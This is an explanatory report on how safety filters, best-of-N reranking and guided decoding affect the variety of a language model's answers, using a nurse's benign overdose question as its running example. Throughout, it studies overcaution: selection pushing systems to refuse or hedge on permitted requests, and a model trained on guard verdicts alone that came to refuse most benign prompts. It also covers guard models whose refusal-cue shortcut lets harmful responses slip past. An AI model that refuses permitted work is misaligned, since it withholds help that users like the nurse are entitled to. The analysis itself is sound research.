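# Do safety-guided search and filtering narrow the range of responses a model gives?

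## How safety search and filtering work, and what "range" means

Safety-guided search and filtering control what a large language model shows its users without changing the model. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and chooses each one partly at random, so the same question can produce many answers. Both methods use a second model, the harm scorer, to rate how harmful a prompt or response is. Filtering discards, blocks or reroutes whatever the scorer rates above a harm threshold. Safety-guided search has the language model write several candidate answers, or several versions of each passage, and keeps the ones that score best. This report uses "selection" to refer to both methods.

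Developers use selection to keep dangerous material away from users, but it may also affect people who ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects. A refusal contains little that a harm scorer could penalize, while a frank answer about drugs or violence may contain a lot. Repeated selection could therefore push a system toward stock refusals, vague warnings and replies that all look alike. The size of this effect depends partly on where in the process developers apply the scorer.

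A nurse might ask a chatbot which common painkillers are dangerous in overdose. Her purpose is harmless, but a person at risk of self-harm might ask in similar words, so the request is benign but sensitive. Without safety search or filtering, the model might answer, naming drugs such as paracetamol and explaining its danger to the liver. It might hedge, giving warnings and advice to see a pharmacist in place of the information. It might comply only in part, explaining that some painkillers can damage the liver or stomach without naming any. Or it might refuse, which would be an over-refusal because the nurse should have had an answer.

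### One request, four designs

A prompt filter scores the nurse's question before the model writes anything. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes such gating as an external classifier that blocks a prompt or a response when the predicted risk is too high, but does not determine what the system should generate instead. The fallback has to come from elsewhere, and may be a fixed message, no answer, or an answer from another model. If the word "overdose" pushes the question's score over the threshold, the nurse gets the fallback each time she sends that wording, however good the model's own answer would have been. If the question passes, the filter has no further effect.

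An output filter checks a response after the model has written it. The nurse receives the response if it passes, and a stock fallback message otherwise. Because the model's responses vary, she may get an answer on one attempt and the fallback on the next. The acceptance rate, which is the probability that a single response passes, determines how often each happens. A hedged response will usually pass more easily than a list of named drugs.

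Some systems run this check while the model is still generating the response. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as a hard stop, where generation ends and a fixed refusal template appears once a passage's safety score drops below the threshold. The paper argues that scores for single passages are noisy, so a rigid threshold causes needless refusals of benign requests and discards reasoning that may have been partly right. It makes this argument to motivate its own alternative, but the nurse's case shows how the problem can arise. One alarming sentence about liver failure, halfway through a sound answer, is enough to stop generation and replace the rest with a refusal.

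In best-of-N reranking, the model writes N complete responses, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that eight attempts at the nurse's question produce five direct answers, two hedges and one refusal. If the scorer considers only harm, the system may well return the refusal, even though most of the attempts were direct answers. If the scorer also rewards helpfulness, the system may return one of the direct answers.

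The search therefore depends on how the helpfulness and harm scores are balanced, as well as on the number of candidates. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtracted a weighted harm score from a helpfulness score and tried different weights on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The chosen responses exceeded the harm limit on average when the weight was too low, and met the limit but were less helpful than they could have been when it was too high.

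Pure reranking always returns a response, even if every candidate is poor. Other versions add a threshold. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a safety model first removes candidates, a reward model ranks the rest, and the system abstains if none remain. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) includes the fallback in the candidate pool from the start, "typically a refusal or a generic safe statement". A refusal is then available for every request, even those the model itself would never have refused.

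Safety-guided search need not return the blandest candidate. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh illustrate the choice with a question about making a strong chemical reaction at home. One answer describes a mixture that gives off toxic gas, another just warns against home chemistry, and a third suggests baking soda and vinegar. Their method looks for answers like the third by weighing helpfulness against risk. It can only succeed if the model has written such an answer and that answer scores well for both safety and usefulness.

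Block-by-block guided decoding selects among candidates while the response is being written. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) divide a response into fixed-size blocks, sample several candidates for each block, keep the best, and continue from there. The nurse's answer might open with "Paracetamol is the main concern" or with "I'm sorry you're going through this", and every later block has to follow from whichever opening the system keeps. Quamar and colleagues found that, on 50 prompts, the variance in candidates' scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so they draw most of their samples for the opening. For a benign request, a scorer that gives higher scores to sympathetic or cautious openings could therefore determine the direction of the whole answer.

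Systems differ a good deal in what they do when no block passes. Quamar and colleagues limit resampling and then accept the best block available. Xu and colleagues go back to an earlier point, insert a sentence that tells the model to check for harm and to end with a refusal if it finds any, and then keep the safest of several new candidates. They aim to avoid needless refusals, though the inserted sentence itself introduces refusal as an option. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead bar the tokens that appeared at the same positions in failed attempts, which forces the model to try different wording. They also tested ARGS, a token-by-token method, and found that it stayed within the safety limit largely by giving very short answers.

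Guided decoding can also filter single tokens. Einbinder and colleagues remove any token after which the predicted chance of a safe response falls below a threshold, and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. They also measure "unnecessary interventions", which are changes to responses that would have been safe without them, such as a change to a sound and harmless answer to the nurse. A stricter threshold increases safety but also causes more unnecessary interventions.

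### Selection and training

None of these designs changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the original spread of answers returns if an operator switches selection off. Training, by contrast, changes the weights and therefore what the model tends to write. Researchers distinguish a base model, which has only learned to predict text, from an aligned model, which has had further training to follow instructions, please raters and avoid harm.

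The same scorer can be used to train a language model and to select among its responses. Safe RLHF, a training method, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and adjusts the language model to raise helpfulness while keeping harm under a limit. Chittepu and colleagues built their two scorers by the same protocol but left the language model unchanged, using the scores to rerank its complete responses or to guide its choice of tokens. Wachi and colleagues also ranked candidate responses with a reward model from the Safe RLHF work. If such a scorer gives higher scores to hedged responses, it can make the responses users see more hedged through training, selection, or both.

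When a deployed chatbot gives the nurse the same cautious paragraph ten times, an observer cannot tell whether a filter removed the other answers or the model no longer writes them. Ji and colleagues tested selection on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on Beaver-7B, which had it. With their method, 91% of Alpaca's responses and all of Beaver's stayed within the safety limit. They also say that the rival methods that subtract a harm penalty were overcautious with answers that were already safe, and so lost helpfulness. This resembles the concern about benign requests, but they measured helpfulness, not the variety of answers.

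### Five senses of range

"Range" can mean at least five things, and studies of selection rarely measure more than one or two of them. The nurse's question illustrates all five.

| Sense of range | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Wording within a response | The answer explains each drug in its own terms. | The answer repeats one warning after every drug. |
| Sample diversity: how much repeated responses to one prompt differ | Ten attempts bring lists, tables and short explanations. | Ten attempts bring one list with one opening line. |
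| Cross-prompt diversity: how much responses to different prompts differ | Questions about painkillers and about bleach get replies suited to each. | Both get the same paragraph of concern and a referral. |
| Mix of response strategies | The system answers most versions of the question and hedges or refuses when the wording suggests danger. | The system hedges on every version. |
| Viewpoints and groups covered | The answer considers children and people with liver disease. | The answer assumes a healthy adult. |

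Templated responses are near-identical replies to many different prompts. A fixed fallback produces them by design, since every blocked user receives the same two sentences. It can do this without changing any response that passes the filter, so the answers that reach the nurse may be as varied as before.

Wording is the easiest of the five to count and probably the least informative. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that outputs can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning. Thirty refusals, each phrased differently, would score well on variety of wording, but none would help the nurse.

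In a small measurement of wording under search, Quamar and colleagues calculated the share of distinct word pairs across a set of DeepSeek-7B's responses to HarmfulQA, a collection of harmful questions. The share was 0.74 with no search, 0.77 with best-of-N and about 0.70 with blockwise search, so the two forms of search moved the measure in opposite directions. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate model predicts the text, fell under both, slightly with best-of-N, from 37.8 to 34.8, and to about 10.6 with blockwise search. Quamar and colleagues read lower perplexity as better fluency, but it also means more predictable prose. These results show that measures of range can disagree. They show little about what would happen to the nurse, because the questions were harmful ones and a word-pair count over a pooled set mixes repetition within a response with similarity between responses.

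More variety across attempts can also mean less variety within a single answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on output variation, distinguishes the two and reports that current models tend to combine several perspectives in one answer, which reduces the differences between responses. A selection step that always gave the nurse the most complete answer would reduce variety across attempts but cover more patient groups, which she would probably prefer.

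Measuring the mix of strategies can also mislead. If a model answers the nurse directly ten times out of ten without selection, but with selection answers five times, hedges three times and refuses twice, its responses are more varied but the system is worse at its job. A study therefore has to report the share of each strategy, because a single diversity score would make this change look like an improvement.

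### When sameness is wanted

Dhingra argues in the survey that variation is good or bad only in relation to a purpose, and describes four purposes. Consistency is better for factual accuracy and safety, while variety is usually better for usefulness to the user and fair representation of different groups, although a user's settled preferences can also call for consistency. A single request can involve several of these purposes. Dhingra gives the example of a question about how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and the avoidance of dangerous doses should stay the same across responses, but the range of treatments offered should be broad.

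The nurse's question divides in much the same way. The list of dangerous drugs should not change from one attempt to the next, so a fall in factual variety would be a gain. The level of detail and the form of the answer should suit the person asking, and the answer should consider other patients as well as the typical adult. A model can also be consistent about safety without refusing. Dhingra distinguishes refusal from "safe completion", in which the model withholds actionable harmful detail but still addresses what the user needs. A system could withhold the same harmful detail from every user and still give each one a different, useful answer.

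Rios-Sialer takes the dependence on context further by asking the people affected to choose which differences matter before anyone measures them. In the paper's experiment on gender, Claude 3.5 Haiku defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship when asked for a love story about a nurse. When the story's opening marked the nurse as male, more of the stories featured same-sex couples. A count of distinct words could miss that pattern completely. The experiment used no harm scorer, so it shows how to look for missing groups but not that selection causes their absence.

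Neither paper settles how to weigh the purposes when they conflict, and Dhingra states that the framework prescribes no resolutions. The framework does narrow the question, since sameness would count against selection only if it removed useful content, suitable forms of response or relevant groups from answers to harmless requests.

### A test that would isolate selection

The ideal test would run the same model with and without selection on benign but sensitive requests, sampling many responses per prompt. Using the same model rules out differences in training. The test would also vary the strength of selection, by changing the number of candidates, the weight on harm or the threshold, to see whether any narrowing grows as selection tightens.

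Wachi and colleagues have already built much of the experimental setup needed to study this question. They drew 256 responses from one model for each of 714 test prompts, applied every method to the same responses, and varied N, the number of candidates each method chooses from, from 1 to 256. They also included a control that picks at random among the responses that pass the filter, which separates the effect of filtering from that of ranking. However, their prompts came from collections of adversarial and harmful requests, and they measured safety and reward, not the range of responses.

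Using this design to measure range requires new prompts and many winners per prompt, as well as many candidates, because sample diversity is a property of the answers that reach the user. With 256 candidates and N = 256, the same candidate always wins, so diversity appears to vanish regardless of the scorer. Twenty independent winners at N = 64 would require 1,280 candidates per prompt. Blockwise search requires even more computation because each response depends on earlier choices and cannot come from a shared pool.

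The choice of scorers and judges matters too. When Wachi and colleagues swapped one reward model for another, keeping the candidates and the filter fixed, the rate of unsafe selections fell with N instead of rising. A test of range that used only one scorer could be just as misleading. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for a pair of dedicated scoring models, which suggests that the general-purpose judge was largely rating overall quality. Such a judge might accept a polite hedge as a good answer. People who know the subject, including a few nurses, would have to label what each response does.

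## What the mathematics of selection predicts

We can predict some of such a test's results from probability theory alone if we know how often the model produces each kind of answer and how the scorer ranks them. A filter rescales the probabilities of the responses it accepts. Best-of-N shifts probability toward the responses the scorer ranks highest, and the shift grows with N. Whether that helps or harms someone like the nurse depends on what those responses are, and we can't derive that mathematically.

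### Filters

Suppose the model gives response y to the nurse's question with probability p(y). A filter accepts some of the possible responses, whose probabilities add up to the acceptance rate, q. If the system keeps sampling until a response passes, the nurse receives each accepted response with probability p(y)/q and never receives a rejected one. Filtering makes every accepted response more likely by the same factor, 1/q, so their relative proportions don't change. If accepted lists were twice as common as accepted tables before filtering, they still are afterwards.

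Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it, for a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, as the sum over all responses of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). This is the average, over the responses the system would now give, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a doubling in likelihood counts for 0.69 nats.

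If a filter passes a fraction q of responses, each response the nurse can still receive becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the average logarithm of that ratio is log(1/q), or −log q. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post about optimizing imperfect scores, gives the same result for a system that returns the first sample to fall in an accepted set. A filter that passes half of all responses shifts the distribution of responses by 0.69 nats, and one that passes 1% shifts it by 4.6 nats.

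Suppose the model answers the nurse's question directly 75% of the time, hedges 20% and refuses 5%. The filter passes 80% of the direct answers, 95% of the hedges and all of the refusals, so q = 0.60 + 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.84. Among the responses that pass, about 71% are direct answers, 23% are hedges and 6% are refusals. The mix barely changes, even though the filter rejects one direct answer in five.

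The KL divergence between full responses is 0.17 nats, but between the shares of the three types it is only 0.003. Almost all of the change is within the types, because it affects which direct answers survive. If the rejected fifth were the answers that state dangerous doses, the nurse could never learn one from the model, but a count of refusals would show almost no difference.

These shares also assume that the system resamples after a rejection. If it shows a fallback instead, the nurse gets a direct answer 60% of the time, a hedge 19%, the model's own refusal 5% and the fallback 16%. If the fallback is a stock refusal, refusals rise from 5% to 21%. A lenient filter may therefore narrow what users see mainly through its fallback.

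Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, deliberately use a filter's tendency to preserve proportions. They remove incorrect answers, keep the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and train a model to approximate the result. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning loses diversity because it concentrates on a few high-probability regions of its target. On a theorem-proving benchmark, their method achieved better coverage than all earlier methods, which they trade off against precision. However, their filter checks for correctness, which is a much clearer test than harmfulness.

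### Best-of-N

The effect of best-of-N on a response depends on the response's rank, not on a threshold. If a single candidate scores no higher than a given response with probability F, then all N candidates, and therefore the winner, score no higher with probability F^N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to give the exact probability that a response wins as F^N minus G^N, where G is the probability that a single candidate scores strictly lower than that response.

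Even a modest N has a large effect. When each individual response is improbable, as with long texts, choosing the highest-ranked of 16 candidates makes a response at the very top of the ranking about 16 times more likely and one in the middle about 2,000 times less likely. A filter, by contrast, never lowers the probability of a response it accepts.

Many papers summarize the overall shift with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. The earliest paper that Beirami and colleagues cite for it, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. At the same average reward, human labelers judged the two about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

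Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one of them. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound again under weaker assumptions that allow several responses to share a score, and showed that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously. The formula is a good approximation for long texts, provided that the scorer gives them different scores and N is small enough that the model rarely generates the same text twice.

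The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. OpenAI calculates that best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats, a divergence that its reinforcement learning typically reached before the true objective began to decline. According to Beirami and colleagues, block-by-block search generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth of the candidates. They also write that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. It is weaker evidence that the model has kept its range of answers, as a simple example shows.

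### A worked example

This example uses the same model, with its 75% direct answers, 20% hedges and 5% refusals, but replaces the filter with best-of-N. It assumes that the scorer always ranks refusals first, hedges second and direct answers last, and that the system picks at random among candidates of the same type. This ranking is a pessimistic assumption, and real scorers may behave differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) even shows a cost model rating a refusal as unsafe.

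Under this assumption, the nurse gets a direct answer only if all N candidates are direct, which has probability 0.75^N. She gets a refusal if at least one candidate is a refusal, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. Otherwise, she gets a hedge.

| Selection | Direct | Hedged | Refused | Entropy over types (nats) | KL divergence from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.69 | 0 |
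| Filter, with resampling | 71% | 23% | 6% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Best of 4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| Best of 16 | 1% | 43% | 56% | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| Best of 64 | under 0.001% | 4% | 96% | 0.16 | 2.78 |

With four candidates, the typical reply is already a hedge. With 64, the system refuses 96% of the time, compared with 5% for the model alone, and gives a direct answer about once in 100 million replies.

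Entropy measures how evenly responses spread over the three types, with a maximum of 1.10 nats when all three are equally common. It nearly reaches that maximum at N = 4, because selection has made the rarer types more common, and then falls sharply. A study that compared only the entropy with no selection and at N = 16 would report slightly more variety, even though direct answers had fallen from 75% to 1%.

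The KL divergence rises steadily with N and stays below the general bound, which is 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats for the three values of N. As N grows, the divergence approaches −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats, because best-of-N with enough candidates acts like a filter that accepts only refusals. A divergence of 2.78 nats is small for a near-total loss of direct answers because the measure averages over the responses the system now gives, so lost responses hardly affect it.

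Averaging over the model's original responses instead gives a divergence of 13.8 nats at N = 64. Mroueh also bounds this reversed divergence, by N − 1 − log N, which grows almost in proportion to N. The reversed divergence is infinite for any filter that removes responses, however few, so it cannot be used to distinguish a mild filter from a severe one.

If the scorer instead ranked direct answers first and refusals last, selecting from four candidates would make 99.6% of replies direct. The mix of reply types would again narrow sharply, but the nurse would be better off.

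A third possibility is a scorer that gives the same top score to every response it classifies as harmless. Suppose that 80% of direct answers, 95% of hedges and all refusals get that score, and that the system breaks ties at random. Best-of-N then returns almost the same mix as the filter (71% direct answers, 23% hedges and 6% refusals), whether N is 4 or 64. The risk of narrowing therefore comes from scorers that rank harmless responses against each other, for example by giving a refusal 0.99 and a sound answer 0.97.

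Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can determine which response it selects. Wachi and colleagues make this point about unsafe responses that get past a filter. In their simplest case, the model has two possible responses, and the rare one, with probability ε, scores slightly higher. It is selected with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, even if the scorer's average error is very small. The same applies to refusals. If 5% of a model's responses are refusals and they always score slightly higher than the rest, best-of-N with 45 candidates selects a refusal 90% of the time.

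### Filtering for safety, then ranking for quality

Constrained best-of-N, the pipeline that Wachi and colleagues study, uses harm only to filter out candidates and ranks the rest by quality. A refusal will usually pass the safety check, but being safer than the other remaining candidates does not raise its rank.

This design helps the nurse if the quality scorer ranks direct answers first, hedges second and refusals last. With the filter from the example and four candidates, she gets a direct answer 97.4% of the time, a hedge 2.4% of the time, and a refusal or fallback about 0.2% of the time. Without selection, she would get a direct answer only 75% of the time. However, the quality scorer can still favor hedged replies if the people whose ratings trained it preferred them.

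The system abstains when no candidate passes, which happens with probability (1 − q)^N. For the example filter, that is 16% with one candidate and 0.07% with four. If the filter passes only one response in ten to a question, the probability of abstaining is 90% with one candidate, 66% with four, 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64. More candidates make the system abstain less often, whereas in the worked example they make refusals more common.

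Wachi and colleagues observed this decline on their harmful and adversarial prompts. With ShieldGemma-2B as the filter, the system abstained on 14.2% of prompts with one candidate and on 1.3%, or nine of 714, with 256. None of the 256 candidates passed on those nine prompts. If the acceptance rate had been about 86% on every prompt, abstention would have disappeared long before N reached 256. Abstaining may be right on harmful prompts, but a benign question with an acceptance rate that low would also get the fallback almost every time, and an average over all prompts would not show it.

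Ranking by quality can favor unsafe responses that the filter missed. That is why swapping the reward model reversed the trend in Wachi and colleagues' main experiment, which used Llama Guard as the filter. The rate of unsafe selections was 9.1% with one candidate. With 256 candidates, it rose to 13.4% under the Beaver reward model and fell to 6.8% under Skywork. Both systems had no safe candidate to choose from in 1.6% of cases with 256 candidates. The difference between them came from how often an unsafe candidate outscored the best safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

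### Putting a price on harm

The Lagrangian version replaces the hard threshold with a penalty on harm. Chittepu and colleagues aim to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the model close to its original distribution and the average harm score below a set limit. Solving this constrained problem leads to their combined score, helpfulness − λ × harm, where λ is the weight on harm. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp((helpfulness − λ × harm)/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The parameter β sets how heavily the method penalizes departures from the original model.

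The multiplier λ sets how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. A direct answer ranks above a refusal only if its lead in helpfulness is greater than λ times its additional harm. When λ is very large, the system returns the candidate with the lowest harm score, regardless of helpfulness. If refusals have the lowest harm scores, too large a λ produces the ranking that the worked example assumed.

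The average cost never rises as λ increases, so Chittepu and colleagues could use binary search to find the λ needed to meet a given cost limit. They used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. In results published in July 2026 for Llama-3.2-3B, where the best of 20 responses was chosen, the required λ rose steeply as the limit tightened. Lower costs are safer, and the average was already −3.50 without any penalty. Limits of −4, −4.25 and −4.5 required a λ of 0.6, 1.7 and 17.4 respectively. No λ could bring the average down to −5.

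Tightening the limit on the harm score from −4 to −4.5 raised the weight on harm 29-fold but lowered the average harm score by only about 0.4. At the higher weight, a direct answer needs a helpfulness lead of more than 17 points for each extra point of harm. A developer who tightens the limit slightly near the edge of what the model can achieve may unintentionally switch from balancing helpfulness against harm to ignoring helpfulness.

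On 1,024 test prompts, setting λ to 0.6, the value calibrated for a limit of −4, gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that don't change the model's weights. Raising λ to 2.0 made the responses less helpful and only marginally more harmless. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, achieved a better balance than either setting.

These comparisons used dedicated scoring models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same systems, its scores for best-of-N hardly changed with λ, so an evaluation using such a judge could miss an excessive penalty. The experiment reported only average scores, not the number of refusals, so the lost helpfulness could have come from refusals, hedges or less useful direct answers.

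Two features of the method could make λ too high for a benign question. The system applies one λ to every prompt and limits the average cost, so harmful prompts in the calibration set can raise the λ applied to the nurse's question. Chittepu and colleagues also re-estimate λ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and use the 97.5th percentile, a deliberately high value, in case real users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

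Pandit and colleagues propose a different penalty for training, which applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. A similar rule for selection could penalize each response only for cost above a limit. If a direct answer and a refusal were both under the limit, the rule would rank them by helpfulness alone.

### Limiting how far selection can go

A designer can also restrict selection directly to limit how much any scorer, even a biased one, can concentrate the system's output. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration with a coverage coefficient. They square each response's probability under the final system, divide by its probability under the filter alone, and sum the results over all responses. The coefficient is 1 if ranking changes nothing after the filter, and it grows as the system favors fewer responses. For ordinary best-of-N without a filter, Mroueh's results imply a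 ceiling of N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, which rises with the number of candidates, N.

Huang, Block and colleagues had already used such a coefficient in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) to study selection with imperfect reward models. They proved that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large, but that a method which penalizes concentration does not. Their experiments on school mathematics problems showed the same pattern. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the other method's accuracy did not decline.

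Wachi and colleagues apply the same penalty after a safety filter. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips the quality scores to a fixed range and maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the amount by which the coverage coefficient exceeds 1. It then picks a response at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. In the limit of many candidates, no response can be more than 1 + (score range)/β times as likely as it was under the filter alone.

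This limit makes a large difference in the worked example, where the filtered mix is 71% direct answers, 23% hedges and 6% refusals. If a badly biased quality scorer gave refusals 1, hedges 0.5 and direct answers 0, best-of-N would return almost nothing but refusals at large N. Constrained pessimistic sampling with β = 1 would give about 59% direct answers, 30% hedges and 11% refusals, even with unlimited candidates. With β = 0.1, it would give 56% hedges, 44% refusals and no direct answers. The method preserves spread only when the penalty is strong enough for the scores in use.

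Wachi and colleagues also prove a general bound on how much the probability of unsafe responses can change. If this probability is κ under the filter and the coverage coefficient is C, the probability in the final system differs from κ by at most the square root of (C − 1)κ(1 − κ). The proof does not require the responses to be unsafe, so the bound also applies to refusals. With β = 1 in the example, C is at most 2, which limits refusals to about 30% for any scorer with the same range. The bound is loose, but it does not weaken as N grows.

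In the toy experiment, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter and received erratic quality scores. Constrained best-of-N chose one of these 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. Constrained pessimistic sampling chose one between 1.5% and 2.4% of the time, regardless of the number of candidates. When the scores for unsafe candidates were no more erratic than those for safe ones, constrained best-of-N stopped choosing unsafe candidates by N = 32, so a large number of candidates did not cause the problem on its own.

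Limiting how strongly selection follows the scorer makes results worse when the scorer is good. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. By the same logic, it would select fewer clear, direct answers for the nurse when the scorer correctly favored them.

Researchers disagree about how much this restraint lowers quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often a response beats another in a pairwise comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues used the average true reward. On the pairwise measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the coverage penalty can do much worse than an alternative penalty that Sriraman and Block propose. They agree with Huang and colleagues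 that best-of-N fails when N is too large.

A softer form of best-of-N also limits the shift. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a version with adjustable selection strength, which becomes ordinary best-of-N when the strength is infinite. At any finite strength, the bound on its KL divergence levels off at the strength times the maximum reward as N grows.

None of these methods can correct the filter's mistakes. Wachi and colleagues warn that if the filter accepts unsafe responses, limiting concentration leaves them in the pool and may still favor them. For benign requests, it matters more when the filter wrongly rejects a useful answer. That answer then has probability zero, and constrained pessimistic sampling cannot restore it because it chooses only among accepted responses.

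Their bound on lost quality includes a separate term for safe responses that the filter rejects. The term is divided by 1 − b, where b is the lowest safety score that passes, so the bound weakens as the filter becomes stricter. At the 0.95 threshold in their main experiments, the division multiplies the term by 20. If a filter rejects every answer that names paracetamol, coverage control will preserve variety only among answers that don't name it.

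## What harm scorers reward

The worked example assumed a scorer that always ranks refusals above hedges and hedges above direct answers, but real scorers are less consistent. Harm classifiers treat almost every refusal as safe, partly because of how developers build the training data. Reward models and language models acting as judges often score a full answer highest, though some model judges rate refusals higher than users do. Most of this evidence comes from harmful or ambiguous prompts, so applying it to a harmless request like the nurse's is an inference.

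### Refusals in the training data

Guard models are harm scorers that learn from large sets of labeled examples to classify prompts and responses as harmful or unharmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) audits two such sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals. All of those refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 19,636 of 19,750 refusals (99.4%) have the same label.

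Refusal wording almost never appears with a harmful label in the data used to train harm scorers, because of how developers collect the responses. They often take unharmful examples from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful examples from models without it. The individual labels are mostly reasonable, since a refusal rarely contains anything dangerous.

During training, a classifier learns to rely on whatever features reduce its labeling errors. In WildGuardMix, the rule "refusal wording means unharmful" would correctly label half of all responses to harmful prompts and mislabel none. In GR-Train, it would mislabel only 114 refusals. Training therefore does little to teach the classifier what else makes a response safe or unsafe once it has recognized a refusal. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut. They found that refusal wording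 makes several widely used guard models more likely to label a response "unharmful", and that the effect is generally stronger in smaller models.

The study covered harmful responses that guards wrongly passed. The concern for the nurse is the opposite error, that a guard might mark down a sound answer because it doesn't sound like a refusal. The same data could cause both errors. If most safe responses to alarming prompts in that data are refusals, a direct answer to such a prompt will look more like the harmful examples. Best-of-N could then select a refusal even when a filter would have accepted the direct answer.

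Developers can instead train a guard on many kinds of safe response. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe Aegis2, a dataset of 17,368 pairs of prompts and responses. They generated most of the responses with Mistral-7B, an older model that complied with many harmful requests, so the data initially contained too few refusals. To fix this, they had another model write 5,200 safe responses. Some refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, give educational background or steer the conversation to a safer topic.

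Feng and colleagues found that two guards trained on Aegis2, or on data derived from it, were much less sensitive to refusal wording than three guards trained on the audited sets. The difference fits their explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways. All 5,200 additions decline harmful requests. Training on them may lead a guard to reward varied deflections as well as stock ones, without leading it to reward careful answers to harmless questions.

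Guards don't seem to need to rely on refusal wording as heavily as they do when judging harm. In seven guards, Feng and colleagues switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components they examined, which made most of the guards far less sensitive to that wording. The guards that also label refusals still recognized real ones about as well as before.

### Training on a guard's verdict alone

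The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the Qwen team trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using only its own guard model's verdicts as the reward. A response earned one point if the guard rated it safe, and none if the guard rated it unsafe or "controversial", a middle label for content whose safety depends on context or policy. The reward did not measure helpfulness.

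The team then tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, or from 6.5% to 95.2% when it reasoned before answering. The team reported only combined rates, but if the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the model refused at least 130 or so of the 210 benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

The same model did about as well as before on mathematics, coding and science questions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general response quality, fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have seen little sign that the model now refused most of the benign prompts in a safety test.

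Selecting responses with the same guard would probably have a smaller effect than training with it. The training prompts were all harmful, so the guard never scored an answer to a benign prompt, and the model began refusing benign prompts too. Training also builds on its own results over many rounds, whereas selection can choose only from what the original model writes. If a filter had discarded the original model's unsafe responses, refusals would have made up only about 20% to 27% of the rest. This estimate counts all refusals as safe, and the range comes from the two judges used to measure safety.

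The Qwen team also tried a reward that included helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, and capped the score at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, below its starting level. According to WildGuard, another guard model, the share of safe responses still rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. A larger Qwen model acting as judge rated 86.5% of the final responses safe, compared with 99.7% for the version trained on the guard's verdict alone, so including helpfulness may have made the responses somewhat less safe.

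The same guard identified both the unsafe responses and the refusals. A developer could also use the penalties to rank candidates in a search, although the Qwen team tested them only in training.

### Disagreement about borderline prompts

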